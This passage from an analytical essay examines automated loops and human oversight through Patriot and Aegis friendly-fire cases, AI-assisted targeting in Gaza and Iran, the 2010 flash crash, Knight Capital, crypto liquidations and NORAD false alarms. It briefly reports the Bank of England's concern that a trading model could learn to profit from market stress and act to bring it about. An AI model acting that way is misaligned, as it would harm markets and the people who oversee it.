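Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, described it as having "automated operations" with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft within two weeks.

On 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar and so threatened the battery. The crew's equipment sent a request for the aircraft's friendly identification code and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the equipment that would have connected them to the wider air picture had not arrived. They fired, killing both airmen.

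The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

The National Interest's *Fact*, an article on pilots' fear of Patriot, reports that the British ultimately blamed the Tornado's faulty identification equipment, while an unofficial account blamed Patriot for misidentifying the aircraft. Both explanations can be true, since the computer made the first error and the missing identification code removed the evidence that could have corrected it. The article also describes pilots dropping decoys and manoeuvring hard when a Patriot radar locked on to them. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot whose aircraft had detected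 such a lock fired at the radar and hit it.

The second loss came on 2 April. After the first, the Army had kept launchers on standby so that no battery could fire by itself. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that operators then saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, perhaps because the radars of neighbouring batteries had interfered with one another. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. One battery was still in automatic mode, so the order removed the human check on its firing, apparently without anyone intending that. The battery fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot, Nathan White.

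Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Michael Vane, the general in charge of Army air defence, asked for a study of the crews the following year because he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with such systems, later wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017) about them. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "is a de facto fully automated system".

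Two of Patriot's 11 launches hit friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. That proportion is a poor measure of how often Patriot misjudged an aircraft, because it leaves out the aircraft nobody fired at. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, pointed out that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error had millions of chances to occur. A tired crew with one minute to act would have to be extremely reliable to catch every error.

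Training and doctrine can affect how people use automated systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same technology differently. It warns that mishaps remain possible even where efforts against automation bias succeed. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* recalls that in December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook a Super Hornet over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected safely. The ship was the USS Gettysburg, which carries Aegis.

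### USS Vincennes in 1988

A crew can stay in control and judge for itself and still not be safe, because trusting machines too much is not the only danger. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, judged for itself. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The airliner climbed along its normal route while its transponder sent a civilian code.

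The crew labelled the approaching aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy". One man picked up a code he associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airfield, where a military aircraft may have been sending it. Another looked for the flight in a civilian timetable and missed it. An officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him. The ship broadcast most of its warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

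As the aircraft came closer, crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up, as if to attack. The ship's recordings show it was climbing throughout. Rogers decided to fire a little under four minutes after he first regarded it as a possible threat. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had followed the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat.

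The Navy's investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the crew had come to expect an F-14 and fitted each new piece of information to that expectation. Aegis had the correct altitude and code, but it did not indicate that the aircraft was civilian, and the crew had already labelled it an assumed enemy. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a changing number on a small screen and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Kahn and colleagues therefore simplify the case a little when they present it as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer.

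Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that choices by procurement officials and contractors were central to how software raised the risk of accidents in both the Vincennes and Patriot cases. By this account, blaming either the people or the machine for the Vincennes accident overlooks the display that linked them, which Navy officials and contractors had chosen years earlier.

The case is still the main objection to treating human checks as safe. Someone had time to recheck the altitude, and the number was correct, but the check failed anyway. A closed loop might not have spared the airliner either. The outcome would have depended on the automatic rules for an aircraft that was labelled an assumed enemy, came from a military airfield and did not answer warnings.

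### Approving targets in Gaza and Iran

The Vincennes crew had to judge one aircraft, but AI-assisted targeting can give reviewers thousands of cases. The evidence about how reviewers handle those cases is also much harder to assess, because it comes mainly from anonymous sources and military spokespeople.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed intelligence officers told them that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the person was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that pace and error rate, one officer could approve the whole list in about five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would be wrong.

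The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. There is good evidence that such systems were used in Gaza, but the 20-second figure remains an allegation that informed researchers doubt. If they are right, the important human decision was where to set the confidence threshold, and careful review of individual targets could not have made up for a permissive threshold.

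The dispute resumed in 2026 with the American and Israeli war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US forces extensively used the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and helps identify targets, and that it reduced work that took hours or days to minutes. In earlier use by an Army corps, Maven had let 20 people match a targeting cell of more than 2,000. Much of the saving may have come from clerical work, but each remaining person is responsible for far more.

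Arab News reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process data. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if this is true, it leaves open how long the humans had to decide and what they could see.

The argument has centred on a US strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The United States has not disclosed whether AI was involved. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from Mehr News, an Iranian agency with an obvious interest in the matter, quotes a senator who saw "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting but wanted to know for certain. People can also hit the wrong building from old data without AI, so the strike is not yet evidence for or against AI-assisted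 targeting.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre, and none from the Pentagon. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with concerns that rapid adoption may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026).

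Settling the dispute would require ordinary records of how many targets each reviewer handled, how long each review took and how often the reviewer rejected a target. A rejection rate near zero would be hard to interpret without an independent check of the targets, because it could result from either a very accurate system or an inattentive reviewer.

### Supervising the limits

Sandberg's analysis suggests a way to decide which checks are worth keeping. He points out that speed matters only in relative terms, so nothing changes if a process and its controller speed up equally. Like Wiener, he sees the danger in a mismatch between their speeds, which he calls a cybernetic gap. This implies that the useful measure is the time the supervisor takes divided by the time one round of the loop takes.

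Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, and each machine its security system isolates leads the system to isolate an average of 1.2 more in the next round. If each round takes two seconds, the whole company is offline in about a minute, and a team that needs five minutes to respond arrives too late. If each round takes 20 seconds, the same team arrives after 15 rounds, when the system has isolated about 87 machines. Slowing the loop to a tenth of its speed helps as much as making the team respond ten times faster, and it is much easier.

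If the loop has to stay fast, people can oversee it by setting its limits in advance. In one of Sandberg's examples, a car's airbag system decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Drivers don't expect to approve that decision, but engineers can spend months developing the rule, crash-testing cars and studying the failures. Airbags are an unusually easy case because an airbag fires once and doesn't set off the airbags in other cars. Sandberg also notes that when events move too fast for careful decisions but still leave time for some response, people can start actions they planned beforehand.

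Bainbridge's argument supports the same conclusion. An operator who cannot check each decision may still judge whether the overall results are acceptable, for example by asking why the server has isolated 40 machines this hour when it normally isolates two. One person can watch that total however many alerts there are, without knowing how any individual score was calculated.

But a limit stops only what it measures. Sandberg warns that automatic halts in financial markets will stop the events their designers described but may let through anything else, which creates a false sense of security. A cap of 50 isolated machines an hour would not protect a hospital if the first machine isolated were the one that all the intensive-care monitors depended on.

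## What happened when trading programs reacted to one another?

Exchanges record every trade, so markets offer better evidence about interacting automatic systems than armies or security teams do. The most closely studied case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That September, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulators for shares and futures, published a joint reconstruction. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints their summary.

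### Thirteen minutes on 6 May

The crash began in E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies and were each worth about $55,000. Investors had worried all day about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index had lost about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company that officials identified as Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it held. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and it sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also factored in price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken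 more than five hours to sell.

The sell program's 9% rule used trading volume to gauge how much selling the market could absorb. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. The likely first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They built up about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 to reduce their risk. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts. The sell program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although buyers who wanted to keep the contracts had arguably not yet absorbed the earlier ones. In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the economist Donald Marron identifies this as the positive feedback behind the crash.

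It is less clear that this loop could have sustained itself. Under a 9% rule, selling one contract leads the program to sell another only if the first accounts for about 11 trades within the next minute. The published figures don't include how often the program's own contracts changed hands. The loop gain from volume alone may therefore have been below 1, in which case the rule sped up the fall but could not have kept it going.

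E-Minis lost about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC adviser (Berman, 2010), reports that offers to buy covered about 100,000 E-Minis at the start of the day, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. With fewer offers left, each sale pushed the price down further, and the faster fall discouraged more buyers.

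Few traders could have seen how thin the market had become, because the offers that were disappearing were further from the current price. Offers close to that price had stayed steady through most of the afternoon, and so had the gap between buying and selling prices.

The high-frequency traders then began to sell mainly to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds, bringing the total drop to more than 5% in under five minutes.

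At 2:45:28, a safeguard in the computers of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where all E-Minis trade, automatically stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

The price recovered after the pause because buyers came back, even though the big seller's program kept selling until about 2:51. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed the CFTC's records of every trade and found that investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 84,000 contracts net while the price fell, and about 110,000 net while it recovered. The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but it gave traders and their programs a chance to enter new orders before the price moved again. The price might have turned without the pause, but the timing makes the pause the most likely explanation.

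### The pauses that made things worse

Individual shares were still in trouble after futures prices had begun to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. They had to decide within minutes whether the prices were real or a data error, whether their firm had reached its risk limits, and whether the exchanges would later cancel its trades. Some feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

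Many trading firms sensibly stayed out of the market. Others traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. As a result, sell orders, including automatic ones that customers had set up to limit their losses, arrived when there were almost no buyers. Some were matched with "stub quotes", token offers that firms posted at absurd prices only because the rules required them to quote something. Shares in well-known companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000.

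Berman points to Procter & Gamble, whose shares were down 23% and, a minute later, 36%. Nobody was willing to spend the roughly $25 million that would have stopped the fall at 23%, although the shares rose more than 25% in the next five minutes. He concludes that firms stayed away because they didn't trust what they were seeing, and that their separate pauses did damage because they started and ended at different times. The pause in E-Minis stopped everyone at once, while a firm that paused alone removed its offers and left everyone else's sell orders running.

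Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their earlier price. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the earlier price. Investigators needed three months just to assemble the share-trading data, because every exchange kept its records differently. Wiener's warning that criticism of a machine might come too late to matter described this situation well, although people could still deal with nearly all the damage afterward.

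### Arguments over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, thought the regulators had blamed the wrong trade. It pointed out that the trade's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and that the seller made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of the seller's contracts were sold while the price was rising. The seller, Waddell & Reed, similarly defended itself in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, saying that the market normally absorbed such trades easily.

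The percentages understate the program's pressure on the price because total volume includes the contracts that fast traders were passing back and forth. Net selling is a better measure. As prices fell, investors who were reducing their holdings sold a net 84,000 contracts, and the program sold about 35,000 of those, or roughly 40%. The program's low share in the final minutes may also result from its one-minute delay. If volume doubles within a minute, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's.

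CME Group is right that others sold more than the program did. The same kinds of investors sold over ten times as much as they had in the same minutes of the three previous days. A large sale in a nervous market with few buyers is therefore a better explanation than the sale alone.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 fastest accounts made the crash worse but did not cause it, although many people blamed high-frequency traders. Suppose buyers are offering to take only 100 more contracts at a price of 1,000.00. A fast program sells them all 100, immediately offers to buy at 999.75, and profits if the price keeps falling. On the three days before the crash, these 16 accounts made about 34% of the sales that accepted a waiting offer, but 55% of those that used up the last 100 contracts at a price. On a calm day, this trading moves prices a few milliseconds early, but in a falling market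 it speeds up every drop and makes it riskier for traders who normally hold contracts for a while to stay in the market.

On 6 May, the fast accounts' share of those final sales was lower, at about 39%, because other traders were doing more of the same thing. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues report in the paper's published version that the fast accounts did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This supports the claim that loops can escalate without any component failing, since the fast programs did roughly the same thing on 6 May as on 5 May. But other researchers can't easily check the result, because the trading records are confidential and the CFTC shut off academic access to them after the first version appeared.

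In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-Mini market. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them, a practice called spoofing. Other traders' programs treat such orders as a sign that the price is about to fall. The CFTC alleged that at times on 6 May 2010, his orders made up more than a fifth of all offers to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

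His guilty plea doesn't show that he caused the crash. The CFTC itself said he switched his program off about five minutes before the price reached its low, and he had spoofed on many other days without a crash. The researchers Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later studied the order records and judged it highly unlikely that his orders caused it. They found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation, which was a large and badly executed sale in a weak market. CME Group (2015) responded to the charges by repeating that the crash "was not caused by the futures market", which is hard to reconcile with the regulators' finding that buyers disappeared there first.

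### How much of the trading was reaction?

The branching ratio is the loop gain for chains of events, and it should have risen that afternoon if programs were mostly reacting to one another. Filimonov and Sornette estimated it for E-Mini price changes from 1998 to 2010. It was around 0.3 until mid-2000, reached 0.6 by 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They link the rise to the growth of automated trading.

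They also compared the price falls of 27 April and 6 May 2010, which were about the same size. The April fall followed a ratings agency's downgrade of Greece's debt, and the branching ratio stayed normal, as one would expect if the market was responding to news. On 6 May, the ratio climbed from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. One outside event leads to about 3.6 price changes in total, including the first, when the ratio is 0.72, and to 20 when it is 0.95.

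In 2013, Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud disputed the long-term rise. Filimonov and Sornette had used windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that the influence of each price change fades quickly. When Hardiman's group allowed for slower reactions, they found a ratio close to 1 throughout the period. They argued that markets had always reacted to themselves this strongly, and that the reactions had only become fast enough to show up in short windows. Filimonov and Sornette replied that methods like Hardiman's can return values near 1 for data whose true ratio is much lower, for instance when the rate of outside events changes.

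The data were also accurate only to the second, so Filimonov and Sornette scattered the price changes within each second at random. At the peak of the crash, 194 price changes occurred in one second, and the method cannot show how any of them set off the others. The contrast between the two days is more convincing than any single value, because any bias in the method should affect both days.

They hoped the ratio could warn of crashes, since it had risen above its normal range by 2:30 on 6 May. They counted a reading as above normal if it was higher than 95% of readings. With a new reading every five minutes, an ordinary trading day would have about four readings above that level. An exchange that stopped trading at each one would often do so when no crash was coming.

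### Price jumps that nobody can see

The flash crash took minutes, but markets also have jumps that end before a person could react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for times when a price moved at least ten times in the same direction and by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such jumps, or about a dozen per trading day. Jumps that lasted more than a second followed a common statistical pattern for price changes, in which jumps become rarer at a regular rate as they get larger, but shorter jumps did not.

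A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues argue that below this timescale markets enter an "all-machine phase", in which people no longer influence prices. They propose a model to explain why this phase should produce more price jumps. Each trader in the model picks a strategy based on the last few price movements. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they have few strategies to choose from. If 100 programs share 16 strategies, about six use each one, and those six buy or sell together without coordinating.

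In the model, when strategies are plentiful, buyers and sellers mostly cancel out, so ten times as many traders make price swings only about three times as large. When programs crowd together in this way, the same increase in traders makes the swings ten times as large.

The model reproduces the short jumps, but other mechanisms could too. Johnson and colleagues had no data on who made the trades, and they acknowledge that such data might be needed to choose between explanations.

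*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two later years and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, 28 January, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. Excluding those events leaves 1,017, still almost twice the 2014 total. These totals cannot show whether jumps have become more common since Johnson's study, because the two studies examined different sets of shares.

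Henrichs and colleagues doubt that most of these jumps are chain reactions. A single jump in the quoted price often accounts for much of the movement, which suggests that one order hit a gap in the waiting orders. The largest jumps in quoted prices tend to occur after little trading, and the difference between buying and selling prices widens beforehand. The events are most common just after the market opens in the morning and just after it closes in the afternoon, when fewer orders are waiting. They favor the explanation that traders, who can be machines or people, cancel orders and leave few offers near the current price, so the next order to buy or sell has to be filled at a distant price.

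The similar patterns in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021 are also evidence against the all-machine explanation. Programs almost completely replaced human traders over those years, so if that explanation were right, the way the jumps arise should have changed.

The effects of thin liquidity may be hard to separate from those of programs reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, buyers disappeared partly because their programs were reacting to falling prices. A cancelled order could also be a response to another program's order a few milliseconds earlier. Henrichs and colleagues say that full records of the waiting orders would help to settle the question. Until someone examines those records, the 18,520 fast jumps are evidence that prices can move too quickly for people to intervene, but not that every jump was an escalation.

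### Knight Capital

A fast trading program can also do ruinous damage without interacting with other programs, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's later order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, incoming orders activated an old function on that server. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but years earlier engineers had moved the part that counted completed trades. Without that count, the function could not detect that an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

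Within 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they arrived. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse.

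Other firms' programs traded with Knight's, but the malfunction did not depend on them. It was much more like Wiener's factory that goes on making bottles than like the flash crash. A component failed and a better installation check would have caught it, whereas no check on a single program would have revealed the loop of 6 May. Knight's 45 minutes are still good evidence about loss of control, because its staff had access to every machine and the authority to switch them all off, but no quick way to find out which switch to use.

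### Risk monitors that sell

In October 2025, programs meant to limit losses worsened a cryptocurrency crash. Exchanges for cryptocurrency futures let a trader deposit $10,000 and take a $100,000 position in bitcoin. The exchange's software continually compares the deposit with the loss. If bitcoin falls by 9%, only $1,000 of the deposit is left, and the software closes the position without human approval, a step called liquidation. This is a closed loop in which the remaining deposit determines when the software acts, as the threat score does in a security system.

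Each forced sale can lower the price and push other traders past their limits. If $100 million of forced sales lowers the price by 0.5%, and that drop forces another $120 million of sales, the gain is 1.2. The selling then grows until the price reaches a level where fewer traders are vulnerable or more traders are willing to buy.

On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded at about $122,000 earlier that day, fell to about $105,000, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value. The data firm CoinGlass counted over $19 billion of liquidations among 1.6 million traders within 24 hours, the most it had ever recorded. That figure is the total size of the positions, so the traders lost less than that. The tariff news would have lowered prices anyway, and a count of liquidations doesn't show how much further the forced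 sales pushed them.

Binance, the largest exchange, had an additional feedback loop. Its customers could use other tokens as their deposit, and Binance valued some of these at the prices on its own market. One of them, USDe, is meant to be worth a dollar but fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere, so customers' deposits lost value at the same time as their positions. Binance paid affected customers about $283 million. It said afterwards that the wider market had reached its low about a quarter of an hour before these tokens collapsed. Binance has an interest in that account, because it would mean the falling deposits added to the damage but did not start the crash.

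Exchanges also have a last resort for when forced sales find too few buyers. In auto-deleveraging, the software closes a losing position against the position of a trader who is winning on the opposite bet, at a price the exchange sets. This interrupts the loop because the losing position is no longer sold on the market, where it would push the price down. Hyperliquid, an exchange that had not used the method on this scale for over two years, said it stayed online that day and was left with no unpaid debts.

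The cost falls on traders who did nothing wrong. If a firm holds bitcoin and bets against it on an exchange as protection, the exchange can close the bet and leave the firm with unprotected bitcoin, which gives it a reason to sell. Tarun Chitra's *Autodeleveraging: Impossibilities and Optimization* (2025) calculates that Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way within 12 minutes, and argues that this was far more than necessary. Hyperliquid's founder disputed the analysis. Both sides accept that the exchange remained solvent, but they disagree about who should pay to stop the loop.

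### AI traders

The programs in these cases followed rules that people had written. Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, reviews the concern that programs which develop their own strategies could make markets less stable. Firms that buy similar models and data from a few suppliers may trade alike, much as in Johnson's crowding model. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has also warned that users who are unsure about their AI tools might all switch them off at once, then wait for others to return first. Something similar happened on 6 May, when firms using much simpler programs withdrew from share trading.

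Direct evidence is scarcer. Svetlova cites the MIT economist Andrew Lo, who blamed synchronised losses among AI models for the fall of 16 March 2020, when major share indices dropped by 12–13%. But a pandemic was closing much of the world economy that week, so investors had good reasons to sell regardless of what their software did. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, though no crash is known to have started that way.

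### How far markets resemble other security loops

The clearest lesson for other systems is that a program can wrongly treat the effects of automated activity as information about the outside world. The sell program treated fast traders' resales as a sign of a healthy market, much as a network monitor can treat machines' retries as a sign of an attack. Pausing one system alone is also dangerous outside trading when other systems rely on it.

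The recovery is harder to reproduce elsewhere. All E-Minis traded on the CME, so it could stop every program trading them with a single rule. Shares traded on many exchanges, and the penny trades occurred there after the futures had already started to recover. Two companies' security products, or two countries' air defences, have no shared exchange that could stop them both.

Markets also have a natural restraint, because when a share falls far enough, someone can make money by buying it. This negative feedback explains why the price could recover on 6 May while people were still selling heavily. Security alarms create no similar incentive. Nobody profits by standing down as a neighbouring base's alarm grows louder, or by reconnecting a hospital's machines while a monitor still scores them as dangerous.

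Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterward, whereas nobody can undo a missile launch. But in 2012 they cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and the firm had to find new investors within days to survive.

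## How close have false alarms in missile warning come to war?

Nuclear warning systems keep people involved in decisions, but several false alarms have still caused military forces to start moving. American officials investigated some of these alarms in enough detail that we can follow the events almost minute by minute.

### From sensor to president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a US Senate report, describes how the American system worked at the time. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor and compared it with the recorded heat of Soviet missiles. Ground radars were expected to detect the missile itself minutes later. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre, and Strategic Air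 Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

Under the two-sensor rule, officers treat an attack as confirmed only when two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects both detect it. Heat from sources other than missiles can set off a satellite alarm, and in 1960 echoes from the moon set off a false missile warning at a radar in Greenland, but a single cause is unlikely to set off both kinds of sensor. If satellites and radars each raised ten serious false alarms a year, each lasting ten minutes and with unrelated causes, a satellite alarm and a radar alarm would overlap about once in 260 years.

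This protection disappears if officers see only a combined picture. A fault in the computers that merge or pass on the data can make it look as if every sensor has detected an attack, so officers also need to see each sensor's own data.

When the data are ambiguous, the command posts confer by telephone. These conferences have three levels, each bringing in more senior people. Hart and Goldwater give the official counts for the 18 months to June 1980.

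| Conference | Who takes part | Number held |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | duty officers at the four command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | all senior officials, including the president | 0 |

Duty officers assessed a possible threat to North America almost twice a week. Most routine conferences dealt with harmless launches, natural sources of heat or changes to the sensors. NORAD said its computers and communications equipment also sent out false information by themselves two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that it is unclear who decided these were random failures, or how.

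A land-based missile takes half an hour to arrive, and detection and conferences use up part of that time. A missile from a submarine could arrive much sooner. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide.

### Launch on warning

The president has so little time to decide because of launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. Missiles in silos cannot move, so a country that waits may lose them. The alternative is to retaliate after the attack with whatever survives, such as missiles on submarines.

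Records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that gets government files declassified, show that American officials argued for decades about whether to launch missiles on the basis of a warning alone. Around 1960, government analysts doubted that the country should do so, because missiles, unlike bombers, could not be called back. According to a witness, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara furiously told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to avoid doing so.

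By the late 1970s the American war plan included the option to launch on warning of an attack. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, thought this option would deter an attack on American silos. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Under President Reagan, official policy was to keep Soviet planners uncertain about launch on warning without relying on it irrevocably.

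A president could therefore decline this option. But it expires within minutes, so a president who wants to use it has to decide before the evidence is complete. Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, explains that the short times force a country to make its assessment and decision procedures "almost automatic".

### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack that NORAD had been using to test its computers appeared on its live warning displays. The same attack appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, and an officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard.

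In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Brown's explanation to Brzezinski for the president. Brown wrote that NORAD's display showed over 200 missiles coming from submarines, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. The conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes. Brown concluded that the system had "worked as designed" and that nobody had put any nuclear forces on higher alert.

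Later accounts are less reassuring. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, which Brown denied. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alarm for a president who wanted to know whether the system was safe, so he had fresh information but also a motive to reassure. The sensors did show that the alarm was false, but the disagreement about the bombers is serious because their crews' movements were what the Soviet Union was most likely to notice.

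NORAD spent months trying to reproduce the failure. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that the exact failure "could not be replicated" and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, so the popular explanation that somebody loaded the wrong tape is also too simple. NORAD then built a $16 million test centre away from the live system.

### The 46-cent chip of June 1980

The false alarms of the following summer came from a test message that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending.

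*False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, gives the timings of two false alarms. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody acted. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, it showed two missiles from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Within two minutes of the first false display that morning, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines, even though it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape.

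Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screens showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles after 12 minutes, and then 220 more that had supposedly landed. Hart and Goldwater report that by then staff at every command post were convinced the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

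But the Pacific Command's procedures called for its airborne command post to prepare for take-off whenever such a conference met. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. A meeting held to calm things down had caused a small escalation. There was no further escalation, and the alert ended 33 minutes after it began.

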